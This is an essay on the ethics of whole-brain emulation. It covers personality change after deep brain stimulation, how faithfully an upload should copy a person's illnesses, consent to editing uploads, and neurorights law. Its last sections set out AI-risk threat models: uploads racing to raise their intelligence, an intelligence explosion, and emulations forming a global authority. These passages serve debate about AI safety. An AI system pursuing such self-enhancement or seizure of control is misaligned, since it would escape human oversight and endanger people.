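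Researchers disagree about how often deep brain stimulation (DBS) changes personality. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018), in *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*, searched more than 1,535 articles and argued that ethicists were treating such changes as established without enough evidence. *Pragmatism and the importance of interdisciplinary teams in investigating personality changes*, a sympathetic reply, warns that unjustified fear of the treatment is itself an ethical problem. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, accept that the evidence needs scrutiny but doubt that the trials Gilbert and colleagues want could show whether stimulation directly changes personality.

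Later work hasn't settled the dispute. A 2021 review by Wilt, Merner and colleagues, *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, identifies a lack of randomised trials as a general weakness. New data are also still scarce. Of the 77 papers covered by a 2025 review, *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, 65 were commentaries, literature reviews and similar texts, ten were interview studies and only two reported original quantitative data.

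In the 2025 study *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, 12 of 17 stimulation patients said they had become less extraverted, and 14 of their 17 relatives said the patient had become more neurotic, meaning more prone to worry and low mood. Eleven of the 17 stimulation patients (65 per cent) also reported becoming less conscientious, but so did 10 of 15 patients (67 per cent) who received medicine through a pump, so something other than stimulation may be responsible. Everyone was answering from memory, and the typical stimulation patient had started treatment about four years earlier, compared with about six months for the typical pump patient.

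*Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function* compared Parkinson's patients who had stimulation with those who took only drugs. It found no significant personality difference between the groups, although both differed from healthy people. Parkinson's disease may therefore explain many of the changes that families attribute to stimulation. Consistent with this, *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* summarises an Australian study of 11 patients and their caregivers in which personality changes were most pronounced when the disease was progressing.

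Gilbert and colleagues seem right that frequent, harmful personality change is unproven, but a comparison of averages could hide a few patients who changed dramatically. Cause would be much easier to establish for an upload, since its maker could run the same saved state with and without the edit and compare the results. The disagreement between patients and relatives would remain, because it is also about which changes matter.

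### What a single fidelity score would miss

Suppose one copy of Joan is as kind as she was but has a memory one standard deviation better, while another has her exact memory but is half a standard deviation less kind. A score that adds up each copy's differences from Joan has to give each trait a weight, and the studies suggest that memory and kindness should have very different weights.

The table's weights come from the old-friend ratings and the two dementia models, with memory loss given a weight of zero where its estimated effect was close to zero. This assumes that gains count as much as losses of the same size, and that the ratings for moral traits in general apply to kindness.

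| Source of the weights | Score for the copy with a better memory | Score for the less kind copy | Closer to Joan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both traits count equally | 1.00 | 0.50 | The less kind copy |
| Old-friend ratings, with kindness counting 1.73 times as much as memory | 1.00 | 0.86 | The less kind copy |
| Dementia model, all three illnesses | 0 | 0.37 | The copy with a better memory |
| Dementia model, Alzheimer's only | 0.28 | 0.26 | Almost equal |

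A lower score means a closer match within each row, but the rows use different scales. In the old-friend ratings, moral traits have more weight than memory, but not enough for a small loss of kindness to score worse than a large gain in memory. In the main dementia model, the small loss of kindness does score worse. No study here asked people to compare those two changes directly, so the evidence supports the general order of importance but doesn't show how large a change in memory would matter as much as a given change in kindness.

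Makers should therefore publish separate results for moral traits and set a separate limit on how much those traits may change. Ordinary cognitive tests won't be enough, since they focus on abilities that participants in these studies considered less central to the self. Joan's relatives could rate whether the upload shows each trait more or less than before, as patients' relatives did in the dementia study. A single memory score would also be misleading, because it could improve even if the upload lost the few memories that mattered most to its family.

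### A different person or a changed person?

People often say that somebody became a different person after a divorce, without meaning that the old one died. The questions in these studies don't always separate the two meanings. In the pill study, the scale ran from the patient being the same person as before to being completely different now. A rating of 60 per cent could mean a large change in one surviving person, or partial survival. The question about Jim is clearer, but participants were, on average, far from certain that he had gone after he lost his conscience. Their average rating was 4.8, only slightly past the neutral point of 4.

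The dementia study has a similar problem. Relatives rated whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger, but 79 per cent of them interacted with the patient every day. A woman who feels she is living with a stranger may still regard him as her husband, with the same past and the same claim on her care. Joan's family could likewise find her upload unrecognisable and still believe it was Joan.

All five of the 2014 studies used American participants, and 81 per cent of the relatives in the dementia study were American. Lee and Feldman cite research that found belief in a good true self across several cultures, but their own sample was also American. The improvements in these studies were also modest. The old friend might have learned French or come to remember experiences more vividly, but he didn't acquire perfect recall. People might find a superhuman memory much stranger, especially if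 the upload could never forget an argument.

Joan may judge changes to herself differently from the way her family would. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that losing every memory of one's life could seem worse to the person it happens to than to a friend. Their later paper adds that moral traits may matter somewhat less when people judge themselves. According to the summary of Prinz and Nichols's work, people who scored higher on a psychopathy questionnaire gave less special weight to morality, and some gave it none. Approval of uploading has been linked to Machiavellianism, a related trait, so early volunteers might worry less about losing kindness than their relatives would.

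These judgements are weak evidence about whether Joan has survived. If her sister and her daughter disagree about the religious upload because one is devout and the other isn't, their disagreement is evidence about their values rather than Joan's survival. Such judgements could still affect the upload's life, because a family that no longer sees Joan in it may stop visiting or stop paying for the computer.

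## Should illness and other flaws be copied, and who decides?

A faithful copy of Joan would forget names and worry as she did. Linssen and Koene similarly expect a copy to share its original's dyslexia. But hardly anyone would want dementia copied, so somebody has to decide which of a person's troubles to copy. The person with the best claim to decide may be dead, too ill to choose, or an emulation that isn't running yet.

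### What would an upload inherit?

Copying an illness can mean copying only the damage it has done, or also the process that causes the damage. In vascular dementia, poor blood flow kills brain tissue, often through a series of small strokes. An upload of a patient would start with the same gaps in memory and reasoning. But it would have no blood vessels, so the dementia wouldn't get worse unless the upload's maker chose to simulate failing arteries, and a maker who cared about the upload would have no reason to do that.

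Chronic pain is less simple because it can continue without a cause in the body, as it does for many people who feel pain in a limb they have lost. The maker could give the simulated body a healthy hip in place of a worn one, which would stop the signals from the old hip. But if Joan's brain had learned to produce pain, a faithful copy of that brain would still produce it. Depression could persist for a similar reason if it consists partly of patterns of brain activity that keep themselves going.

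Dying also damages the brain, because its cells begin to fail within minutes of losing their blood supply, and preservation may harm it further. A brain scanned after death is completely inactive, so an exact copy would do nothing. To produce a working upload from such a scan, the maker must restore the copy to a state from at least a few minutes earlier, which makes it hard to object to repair on principle.

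Even a healthy person's upload could become mentally ill. In *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023) argue that all mental functions are functions of the brain, that the human brain has a tendency towards mental disorder, and that an emulation by definition replicates the brain's functions. They conclude that the emulation will have the same tendency. They cite a figure that 21 per cent of American adults experienced mental illness in 2020. They set aside brains that are already ill, because the copy would inevitably be ill too.

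The conclusion is probably right for a very detailed copy, but the argument has a gap, because a propensity to go wrong isn't a function. A steel copy of a wooden chair does everything the original does, but it can't get woodworm. Likewise, a simplified model might match Joan's abilities and yet break down in different ways, because the modeller left out the chemistry that might have made her ill. It might also develop troubles that she could never have had. Krzanowski and Krzanowski mention flaws in construction as a second source of mental disorder, but they don't pursue the point.

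A propensity to illness matters more for an upload than for a living person, because an upload may live much longer. If a healthy upload had a 1 per cent chance each year of a first serious episode, it would have a 63 per cent chance of having one within a century.

### Which Joan should the maker restore?

To repair an upload, the maker needs a standard for what it should be like afterwards. The obvious candidates are the person as they were shortly before dying, the person at an earlier and healthier age, and the person they wished to be. The table applies each standard to some of the conditions above.

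| Condition | As the person was shortly before dying | As they were at an earlier, healthy age | As they wished to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory loss that began at 58 | Copy it | Repair it | Repair it, and perhaps go further |
| Dyslexia | Copy it | Copy it, since no earlier age was free of it | Depends on the person |
| Vascular dementia | Copy the damage | Repair it, as far as anyone knows what was lost | Almost certainly repair it |
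| Depression of five years' standing | Copy it | Repair it | Usually repair it, if they could still wish for that |
| Pain that the brain now sustains | Copy it | Repair it | Repair it |
| Damage from dying | Leave it out | Leave it out | Leave it out |

An earlier age is a reasonable standard for Joan's memory. Restoring how well she formed memories at 45 doesn't mean deleting what she has learned since. But her abilities peaked at different ages. Suppose she would have scored 110 for memory and 95 for vocabulary at 25, but scores 85 and 115 at 60. Her average was 102.5 at 25 and is 100 now. If the maker restores each ability to its peak, the upload will average 112.5, which is higher than Joan's average at any time in her life, even though each change only restores an ability she once had. A maker who wants to repair her without improving her should choose one age for all her abilities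 and accept that some may get worse, or restore only what illness took away.

Following Joan's wishes is the most respectful standard, but also the least stable. On Monday she may have wished to be calmer, and on Tuesday she may have been glad of her caution. There is also no limit to what she could wish for, so this standard can't separate repair from improvement.

Engineers could often use the scan alone to find and remove the damage from a stroke, because dead tissue looks different from living tissue. Many psychiatric illnesses can't be identified this way. The philosopher Anneli Jefferson argues that for many of them, we can describe what is wrong with the brain only by reference to what is wrong with the mind. Harriet Fagerberg, in *Why mental disorders are not like software bugs*, rejects the popular idea that a mind can malfunction while the brain works perfectly, as faulty software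 can run on a sound computer. She concludes that mental disorders are necessarily brain disorders. The two views are compatible. Joan's anxiety may be entirely a matter of her brain, so a good scan would capture it, but engineers couldn't tell from the scan alone which pattern was an illness and which was a sense of responsibility. They would have to ask how Joan lived and whether the worry did her more harm than good.

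### Filling in what is missing

Some memory loss is a failure to find memories that still exist. In 2016, Dheeraj Roy and colleagues at MIT studied mice with a condition resembling early Alzheimer's disease. The mice didn't remember a place where they had received a shock, but they froze in fear when the researchers used light to activate the cells that had been active during the original experience. If Joan's memory for names is like this, the maker could strengthen the weakened connections and recover names she had really learned.

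If the connections have gone, the scan doesn't contain the names. The maker can rebuild the missing tissue in a typical human pattern, which may restore a general ability such as forming new memories, but not Joan's memory of the afternoon she met her husband. If the maker fills that gap using her husband's account, the upload will have a memory the maker created and will not be able to tell it from the others.

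The maker could expose such inventions by filling the gap in 100 different ways, each consistent with the surviving tissue, and asking each version the same question. If 95 versions give the same name for Joan's first teacher, the surviving tissue probably supports that answer, but if they give 60 different names, the maker is guessing. The versions can also agree because they share an assumption. For example, they might all remember a cake at the wedding because most weddings have one.

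This test would also mean starting 100 people and keeping one. The Carboncopies Foundation lists discarding imperfect emulations during model selection as one of the ethical issues in developing working emulations. When a personal memory is missing, it seems better to leave the gap, tell the upload about it and let her family describe what happened. People with amnesia learn about their past this way, and they know which parts they were told.

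### When a repair is also an improvement

Suppose Joan's brother has dyslexia and has never read easily. Giving his upload ordinary reading ability would be a repair if the maker compares him with other people, but an improvement if the maker compares him with his own past, since he never read that well even when healthy. Both comparisons have drawbacks.

If an upload were judged only against the person's own past, no condition the person was born with could be treated. Comparing the upload's test scores with other people's might also mislead, because the norms reflect the people psychologists tested to set them. Linssen and Koene note that such norms can be misleading for people from other cultures. A maker relying on them could "repair" a healthy upload of someone who had grown up in a different culture.

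A more basic objection is that some traits doctors class as disorders are part of who a person is. In a 1993 essay, "Don't Mourn for Us", the autistic activist Jim Sinclair argued that autism can't be separated from the person, so parents who wish their autistic child didn't have it are wishing for a different child. On this view, editing an upload to remove autism would replace the person rather than cure them.

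The objection is convincing for traits that have shaped how someone perceives the world since birth. It is much weaker for pain or dementia, which usually interrupt a life already under way. It also can't settle what to do for everyone with the same diagnosis, since one person may treasure a trait that another would gladly lose. In *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985), the neurologist Oliver Sacks describes Ray, a weekend drummer with Tourette's syndrome. A drug controlled his tics but dulled his playing, so he eventually took it only during the working week. An upload could make this kind of adjustment far more precisely, if it were allowed to choose.

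Part of the harm also comes from a person's surroundings. Joan's brother struggles because forms and road signs are designed for people who read quickly. His upload could have any text it looked at read aloud immediately, and might then see little reason to change its brain. Makers ought to offer changes like this first, because they are easier to reverse and don't require anyone to decide whether dyslexia is an illness.

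All of this suggests that whether a change is a repair or an improvement should matter little in deciding if it is permissible, and that the person's consent should matter more. The distinction is still a useful default when the person's wishes are unknown. If Joan left no instructions, her maker can more safely assume that she would want a recent loss restored than that she would want a memory she never had.

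### Whose consent counts?

Consent matters only if an emulation is someone who can be wronged, and people disagree about whether it could be. Linssen and Koene report that the philosopher Francesca Minerva discusses proposed grounds for moral status, including consciousness, self-awareness and understanding oneself as a continuing subject of experience. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy for judging how to treat virtual animals. The bioethics news site BioEdge summarises his advice as assuming that an emulation could have whatever mental properties its original had, and treating it accordingly. By that rule, we should treat the copy of a brain in pain as if it were in pain too.

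Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, think that if a system has even a 1 per cent chance of having human-like moral interests, treating it in ways that would seriously wrong a person requires justification. That seems right for Joan's upload, which would be much more likely to have such interests.

Joan could give advance instructions, based on what she knows of her own life. But she has never been an upload, and her illness may already have affected her judgement when she writes them. Under English law, an advance decision to refuse a treatment can bind doctors, but an advance request for a treatment can't.

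Philosophers have argued about a similar problem in dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a cheerful woman with Alzheimer's disease, and supposes that while well she had asked not to be kept alive in that condition. He thinks her earlier wish should prevail. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that people can't foresee what such a life will be like, and that Margo's present interests count. Joan's case is easier if the maker edits the scan before running it, because no contented upload exists yet to disagree with her. Once the upload has woken, her case is as hard as Margo's. If the upload is not Joan, her instructions are more like a parent's choice for a child, and she has less authority to demand changes that only she would want.

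The unmodified upload knows what its life is like and can say what it wants, but its illness may influence its answer. A depressed upload might refuse treatment because it thinks it doesn't deserve to feel better. It might even ask to be deleted along with all its backups, which Linssen and Koene compare to euthanasia. They expect the companies that run uploads to differ on whether to grant such requests. Someone with advanced dementia may not understand the offer of treatment at all.

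The edited mind's own approval is the easiest to obtain and the least valuable. Bradley and Saad imagine Emma, an emulation built from the scans of thousands of people, whose owners reshape her beliefs and goals until she wholeheartedly accepts her work. Their "start-up problem" is that Emma would have to consent before the reshaping began, but the reshaping is what produces her consent. Her consent would also have to be informed, and her owners deceive her throughout. It might also lapse as her psychology changed. Bradley and Saad add that treatment mainly for someone else's benefit, like donating a kidney to a stranger, needs stronger evidence of consent.

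Emma's case is worse than Joan's because there was no coherent Emma to ask beforehand. But a maker who edits Joan's scan without asking her creates the same problem by choice.

An edited mind's approval may be weak evidence that the edit was good. Suppose a proposed edit is equally likely to be good or bad for the upload. The upload approves of a good edit 95 per cent of the time, and of a bad one 90 per cent of the time, because the bad edit also makes it easier to please. If the edited upload approves, the chance that the edit was good rises only from 50 to 51 per cent. If it objects, the chance falls to 33 per cent. Reviewers should therefore take complaints from edited uploads much more seriously than praise. Approval is stronger evidence when the edit leaves the upload's standards alone. If the maker has restored its hearing and it says that music sounds right again, reviewers have no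 special reason to doubt it.

When neither Joan nor her upload can decide, someone else has to decide for them. IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically* discusses "mindclones" made from records of a person's life. It suggests that a review board, a lawyer or a specially certified psychiatrist could consent on behalf of a mind that can't, and that testers should put a mindclone with a serious problem to sleep to keep it from suffering. Sleep is a good first response because it commits nobody to anything. But a guardian paid by the maker has an interest in consenting, and an upload that sleeps indefinitely has gained nothing from being made. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg has raised the same difficulty, asking whether we would indefinitely store an emulation whose life isn't worth living.

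### A safeguard and its costs

One procedure tries to combine these kinds of consent. The maker first runs an unmodified copy of Joan. An adviser who doesn't work for the maker explains what has happened and what changes are possible, and checks that the upload understands. Suppose the upload chooses to restore its memory and halve its anxiety. The maker saves the upload's state, makes the edits and restarts it. Three months later, a panel compares the edited upload with the saved state and with what it said it wanted before the edits. If the edits have gone badly wrong, the panel can order the maker to restore the saved state.

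The most obvious drawback is that the upload has to experience the illness before anyone treats it. A few more days of worrying seems acceptable for Joan, but even an hour of severe pain might be cruel. In that case, the maker should relieve the pain temporarily without affecting the upload's judgement. Blocking the signal from a simulated hip is better than making the upload stop minding the pain. Bradley and Saad warn that building an emulation with its pain centre disabled would probably impair how it functions, so the relief should also be as narrow as possible. They also point out that a company has more reason to prevent the appearance of suffering than suffering itself. An upload that no longer complains would satisfy such a company whether or not it still suffers.

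The procedure fails for the uploads that most need repair. An upload with severe dementia, for example, can't choose its own treatment, and running it unmodified would only frighten it. In that case the maker would have to rely on Joan's advance instructions or on a guardian, and should repair just enough for the upload to make the remaining decisions itself.

Returning to the saved state also involves a loss. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg describes an emulation that is destroyed and then restored from a backup, losing only its memories since the backup. He calls such losses "partial deaths" and suggests they may not be as bad as ordinary death. That description fits a return after a small edit. But if the edit changed the upload greatly, the mind that disappears may be a different person from the one that comes back, and it may be begging to stay. A return therefore does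 the least harm after small edits, when it is least likely to be necessary.

The panel will also make mistakes. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 edited uploads have been seriously harmed, and the panel detects 80 per cent of these but wrongly judges 10 per cent of the other 950 to be harmed. It will order 135 returns, 40 justified and 95 mistaken. Even if it misjudges only 1 per cent of the unharmed uploads, about one return in five will be a mistake.

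I think the panel should first try to undo the edit in the running upload, which would preserve its recent memories. If that fails, the panel could force a return to an earlier copy when the edited mind can no longer understand its own situation, or when the evidence of harm is overwhelming. Otherwise it should offer a return and let the upload refuse. This protects uploads less against edits that make them too contented to complain, but a broader power to force returns would let the panel regularly end minds that are doing well.

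The backup doesn't remove all these difficulties. Bradley and Saad argue that saving copies reduces the risk of wrongful destruction only by increasing the risk of wrongful creation, and they ask what would stop someone from eventually destroying the backups too. A maker can reduce the second worry by promising to keep each saved state for a stated period, though someone has to enforce the promise.

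The philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski thinks protecting vulnerable emulations depends more on how institutions are designed than on individual ethics, and he prefers several competing institutions to one central authority. For Joan, this would at least mean that the company running her upload didn't also choose the adviser, hold the backup and appoint the panel. But competition only protects people who can leave, and an upload with dementia can't compare providers, so it would still need a guardian with the power to move it.

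### Minimum quality, liability and unequal copies

Some flaws are introduced by the copying and were never Joan's. Linssen and Koene propose regulations that set a minimum acceptable fidelity, along with standards for backups and protection against viruses, which they suggest could serve as something like human rights for emulations. They also suggest that uploads own the hardware they run on, as people own their bodies, which would settle many of the questions about who decides.

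A minimum-fidelity rule should restrict departures from the original that nobody chose, such as missing synapses, and allow changes that Joan or her upload has agreed to. If the rule only required a close match, it would be illegal to repair Joan's memory but legal to copy her dementia exactly.

Liability would depend on the same distinction. Linssen and Koene want clear responsibility for defects that exist from the start and for damage from running an upload for a long time at too low a fidelity. If Joan's upload lacks a memory and the maker blames her illness, she isn't there to say what she remembered. The fairest rule would require the maker to show that the memory was already gone, since only the maker could have tested Joan before the scan and kept the records. Makers would then have a strong reason to test thoroughly, but they might also refuse to scan people who were already ill.

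Companies would probably sell emulations of different quality. According to Linssen and Koene, people who can't afford an expensive version might have to live with mental or physical impairments. A cheap model could leave an upload prone to mental disorders, including some that don't exist in nature. Buyers of the best versions would gain an advantage in business, which would help them pay for the next upgrade. Competition between companies might bring prices down, but an upload whose model runs on only one company's hardware couldn't easily switch to another, and a company with a monopoly would have less reason to improve its product.

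Among these inequalities, running on a crude model is more serious than running slowly, because it may make an upload ill. An upload that runs at half speed may lose its job to a faster one, but it still has Joan's memories and temperament. Gizmodo's report on Sandberg raises the possibility of a right to run in real time, so that emulations can deal with the rest of society. That right deserves attention, but a minimum standard for fidelity should come first.

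Such a standard would also harm some people by pricing them out of uploading. A person who believes that uploading is survival might prefer an imperfect copy to none. Public funding could help, as could a duty to keep the original scan so that the maker could later build a better model from it. But by then the upload would have had experiences of its own, and the new model would have to include what the upload had learned while running on the old one.

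### What neurorights laws cover

Linssen and Koene want to extend "neurorights", protections that the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and others have proposed for people who use devices that read or alter the brain. The proposals cover mental privacy, personal identity, free will, fair access to enhancement and protection from biased algorithms. Legislators have mostly taken up privacy.

Chile went further than most countries when it amended its constitution in 2021 to require that technology respect people's physical and mental integrity, and that the law protect brain activity and the information obtained from it. In 2023, its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data that its headset had collected from a former senator. In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut passed similar measures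 in 2025. UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025.

These laws could protect some of the recordings that Joan's maker takes while she is alive. They may not cover her scan, because California defines neural data as information from measuring the activity of a person's nervous system, and an image of preserved tissue shows only structure. It is also unclear how far a consumer privacy law protects someone who has died.

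None of these laws treats an emulation as a person, sets a minimum fidelity, specifies who may edit an upload, or gives an edited mind a hearing before somebody restores its backup. Privacy law could even put an upload at risk, because it often lets people demand the deletion of data about them. If Joan were still alive and a court regarded her upload as her data, she could have it erased. Chile's protection of mental integrity comes closest to what an upload would need, since an unwanted edit would clearly violate it, but a court would first have to accept that the upload had a mind of its own.

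## If uploads would be improved anyway, is a faithful copy still worth making?

Suppose everyone involved in Joan's scan expects her upload to change within a year. The upload's maker could save money by leaving out her anxiety and copying her memory only roughly, since somebody will soon alter both. Some people go further and argue that faithful emulations would exist only briefly, or that nobody would ever finish one. If they are right, the maker needs a good reason to pay for a faithful copy.

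### The short-stage argument

In *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, the main contributor argues that emulations are malleable, so whoever controls one will want to change it, whether to get more work out of it or to enjoy life more. After enough changes, it is no longer a copy of anyone's brain and counts as a neuromorphic system. The contributor concludes that human emulation would not last long enough to be a recognisable stage in the development of AI, and that an economy of emulated workers is almost certainly science fiction.

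The same discussion opens with a stronger claim, that emulations would be obsolete before anyone could make one. Engineers who only want a useful program can borrow discoveries from researchers trying to match real brain tissue, then save computing by dropping any detail they don't need. They might be selling a program that learns as the cortex does before Joan's maker has finished simulating her hormones.

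The argument could fail in several ways. Brains may be too tangled to redesign, and employers may get the workers they want by choosing whom to copy. If most uploads had only a few edits, they would still be emulations. A reader in the discussion also points out that emulations of simpler nervous systems might remain useful even if the argument is right about human ones.

Salamon also says that emulation is "not a stable state", and her first reason implies that even a world of perfectly faithful, unedited emulations could be short-lived. If human researchers can design an AI as capable as themselves, emulated researchers can do it sooner, so emulation would lead to such an AI unless somebody permanently stopped the research. She lists the possible stable outcomes as totalitarianism, human extinction, and an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, with or without human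 control.

Hanson doubts that redesigning minds would be easy, but he accepts in his 1994 article that the upload era would end once people could substantially modify minds, or once AI could compete with uploads. The dispute is about how long that would take, which depends partly on whether we count calendar time or the time uploads experience. Hanson imagines uploads with bodies seven millimetres tall that think and move about 260 times as fast as we do. If the era lasted four calendar years, they would live through more than 1,000 years of it, and Joan's upload could spend all that time with a bad copy of her memory.

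Faithful copies could also be kept after employers had no use for them. Even if altered workers took every job, Joan's family could keep her unedited upload running for as long as they could pay for the computer, or store it cheaply and run it later. The short-stage argument is a prediction about what most emulations would be like, and Joan's family doesn't need her upload to be like most others.

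### Why start with an accurate copy?

A maker without an accurate copy can easily mistake a partial repair for an improvement. Suppose Joan's upload scores ten points below her on a memory test because it is missing synapses, and an edit then raises its score by eight. The edited upload remembers more than before, but still scores two points below Joan.

Running the same emulation with and without the edit would show what the edit did to this copy, but the result may not apply to a more accurate one. If the emulated cells respond to dopamine more weakly than Joan's do, an edit that strengthens the response will seem to enhance her memory when it has only corrected the error. In an accurate copy, the same edit could make the response too strong.

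An accurate copy also lets the person choose their own edits. If copying errors have made Joan's upload reckless, it may accept edits that she would have refused. A maker who edits the scan before running it has to guess what the upload would want. Suppose 70 per cent of people like Joan would decide to lose their anxiety after a month as uploads. Removing it from everyone in advance would take it from the 30 per cent who would have kept it. If the maker copies the anxiety and then offers to remove it, nearly everyone can get what they want, though the 70 per cent have to live with it for a month first.

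Later editing also can't recover what the scan missed. Information theory makes this precise. Let J be the state of Joan's brain, S the scan, and E an edited emulation that the maker builds from the scan alone. Then

I(J; E) ≤ I(J; S),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. This is called the data-processing inequality, and it means that no amount of editing can make the emulation reveal more about Joan than the scan did. It applies to an AI far cleverer than any human engineer. A diary or a husband's account could supply extra facts, but not the lost memory itself. Losing a few synapses need not destroy a memory, since the brain may spread it across many of them. But once the surviving synapses no longer determine what the memory was, it has gone for good.

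Some early errors are easier to fix. If the maker used crude equations for the neurons, anyone who still has the scan can build a better model later. They can correct the scan only if the tissue survives, and some imaging methods destroy it. A maker with a limited budget should therefore spend most of it on the scan and its storage, and accept a simpler model at first. But the model has to be good enough to produce an upload that can bear to live. Hanson expects that uploads whose models get important details wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion, would probably go mad or attempt suicide.

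The maker can reasonably save money by not copying anything that an edit is certain to replace. If Joan wants a new body without arthritis, the maker doesn't have to reproduce the limp she developed to protect her hip. But unless the maker knows which circuits control the limp and whether they do anything else, it would be safer to copy the limp and let her upload learn to walk normally.

### How much fidelity does each purpose need?

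The case for fidelity varies with what the emulation is for. The table sets out six purposes.

| Purpose | What the emulation must match | Changes it can tolerate | Is a faithful copy worth making if edits will follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | The original's memories, values, character and attachments | Repairs, and improvements that the upload chooses and can absorb | Yes, because editing can't restore lost memories |
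| Labour | The skills and judgement the job requires | Almost any that raise output | Only until something cheaper does the job |
| Studying human brains in general | How human brains work, though not one person's memories | Any, if an unedited copy is available for comparison | Yes, for that comparison |
| Predicting a living person | That person's reactions, kept up to date | Only updates that follow changes in the person | Yes, but editing would spoil it for this purpose |
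| Offspring | Whatever the parent hopes to pass on | Most that leave a healthy mind | Partly, as a sound starting point |
| Safer AI | Human motives and judgement | Higher speed and more copies, but few edits to the brain model | Yes, because edits could remove the advantage |

If faithful emulations were only a short stage before improved ones, science would be the purpose least affected, because researchers can learn from an emulation even if nobody runs it for long. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* argues that emulations would be realistic like living brains but easy to change like software. Researchers could try some experiments on a model before repeating them in living brains, which might save resources in fields such as mental health. No existing model meets all of the essay's minimum requirements for an emulation, which are the brain's wiring, some cells other than neurons,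 chemical systems such as hormones, accurate activity, and the brain's ability to rewire itself.

Prediction needs a very close match to a living person, which the most detailed scanning methods can't provide. *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports on a review in which researchers led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick argue that a "digital twin" of a brain has to represent one living person and change as new measurements of that person arrive. Electron microscopy generally requires preserved tissue, so it can't follow Joan from year to year. The researchers instead expect digital twins to combine detailed maps of small regions, statistics about cells and circuits over larger areas, and MRI scans of the individual.

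A 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China shows how much such a mixture can leave out. According to Asimov Press, the researchers simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of normal speed. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. A model like this could hardly contain the researcher's memories. More data may help. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project that plans to spend five years collecting it, though there are still doubts about whether the twin will be feasible or useful.

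A contributor to the discussion about shredding emulation suggests another use for prediction. Two people could let their emulations live through many possible futures together before deciding whether to become a couple. The contributor recognises that using emulations as test subjects is ethically doubtful. Fidelity makes this worse, because the more accurately the emulations represent the two people, the more reason we have to think that they would suffer in the futures that go badly.

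### Would emulations be safer than designed AI?

Some people want faithful emulations because they fear other kinds of AI. Engineers who design a powerful AI from scratch may fail to give it goals that leave room for people. Salamon argues that we know relatively well what to expect from emulations, because they would start with human values. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Whole brain emulation*, adds that they might be easier to understand than other AI, and that emulations of worms and other simple animals would give us some warning. But it doubts whether human motives would survive in such a strange environment, and points out that people can be selfish and cruel.

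Salamon also thinks emulation could provide time to make AI safe. The United States was about four years ahead of the next country in building an atomic bomb. If a country with a similar lead ran emulated researchers at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety. Computers would also seem slower to them, which would make it easier to keep track of an experimental AI. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes no rival obtains emulations in the meantime. The researchers might also spend much of that time waiting for physical experiments.

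*3. Uploading*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, argues that human values wouldn't make uploads safe, since Stalin had human desires but didn't care about other people's. The essay also warns of a race in which uploads keep increasing their own intelligence. Someone who uploaded early and reached an IQ of 1,000 would still be helpless against an upload with Stalin's morals and an IQ of 10,000. It concludes that people need a trustworthy AI before they can safely allow uploads, because only something cleverer than the uploads could enforce the law among them. A reader replies that if AI safety research is stuck, researchers could monitor and edit an emulation in a laboratory until they trusted it more than an artificial network. The reader admits that experimenting on an enslaved, humanlike mind would be "pretty dystopian".

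The race in the essay depends on editing, but a safety project might not need any. Unedited emulations would still be powerful because people could run them quickly and make many copies without changing the brain model. Researchers could choose trustworthy people, copy them accurately and leave the copies unedited. Shulman similarly recommends shaping the character of early emulations through careful selection, testing and cultivation. He suggests that they could then form a single global authority in which humans kept more influence and the emulations' values stayed closer to human ones. But leaving minds unedited would be difficult if rivals gained an advantage by editing theirs, and power could still corrupt a trusted person.

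Emulations might also add a dangerous transition without removing the later one to more capable AI, as 80,000 Hours points out. Let e be the chance of disaster from emulations, a the chance of disaster from AI afterwards, and d the chance if AI arrives without emulations. Developing emulations first is safer only if

(1 − e)(1 − a) > 1 − d.

Suppose d is 20 per cent and e is 8 per cent. Then a must be below about 13 per cent, so emulations would have to reduce the later risk by more than a third. Editing makes this harder. If competition strips emulations of the motives that made them attractive, e rises, and the altered emulations may do little to reduce a.

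### Could the research do more harm than good?

Some critics think that trying to build emulations is dangerous even if finished emulations would make the world safer, because the research could lead to dangerous AI first. To copy Joan, researchers need to model her wiring, her brain's fast electrical activity, the slower changes that allow it to learn, and much else. They will probably master these gradually, and might have a good model of how a patch of cortex learns long before they can copy a person. AI developers could enlarge that model and train it for their own purposes, producing a powerful system without human motives.

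Shortcuts could make the problem worse. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that it will probably never be possible to record every cell's activity across a human brain, so modellers will have to extrapolate from animals. Modellers may also be tempted to fill gaps by training the emulation until it performs well. But this kind of training rewards anything that improves performance, so the emulation could become more capable without becoming more human. Researchers could try to avoid this by copying only the brain's fast electrical activity and ignoring how it learns, but Joan's upload would then be unable to form lasting memories and would be of little use for safety research.

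The size of this effect matters a great deal if the project is unlikely to succeed in time. Suppose emulations would lower the risk of disaster from 20 to 15 per cent if they came first, and a project has a 5 per cent chance of producing them in time. The project would do more harm than good if its partial results raised the risk by more than about a quarter of a percentage point when it failed. With a 50 per cent chance of success, the threshold would be five points.

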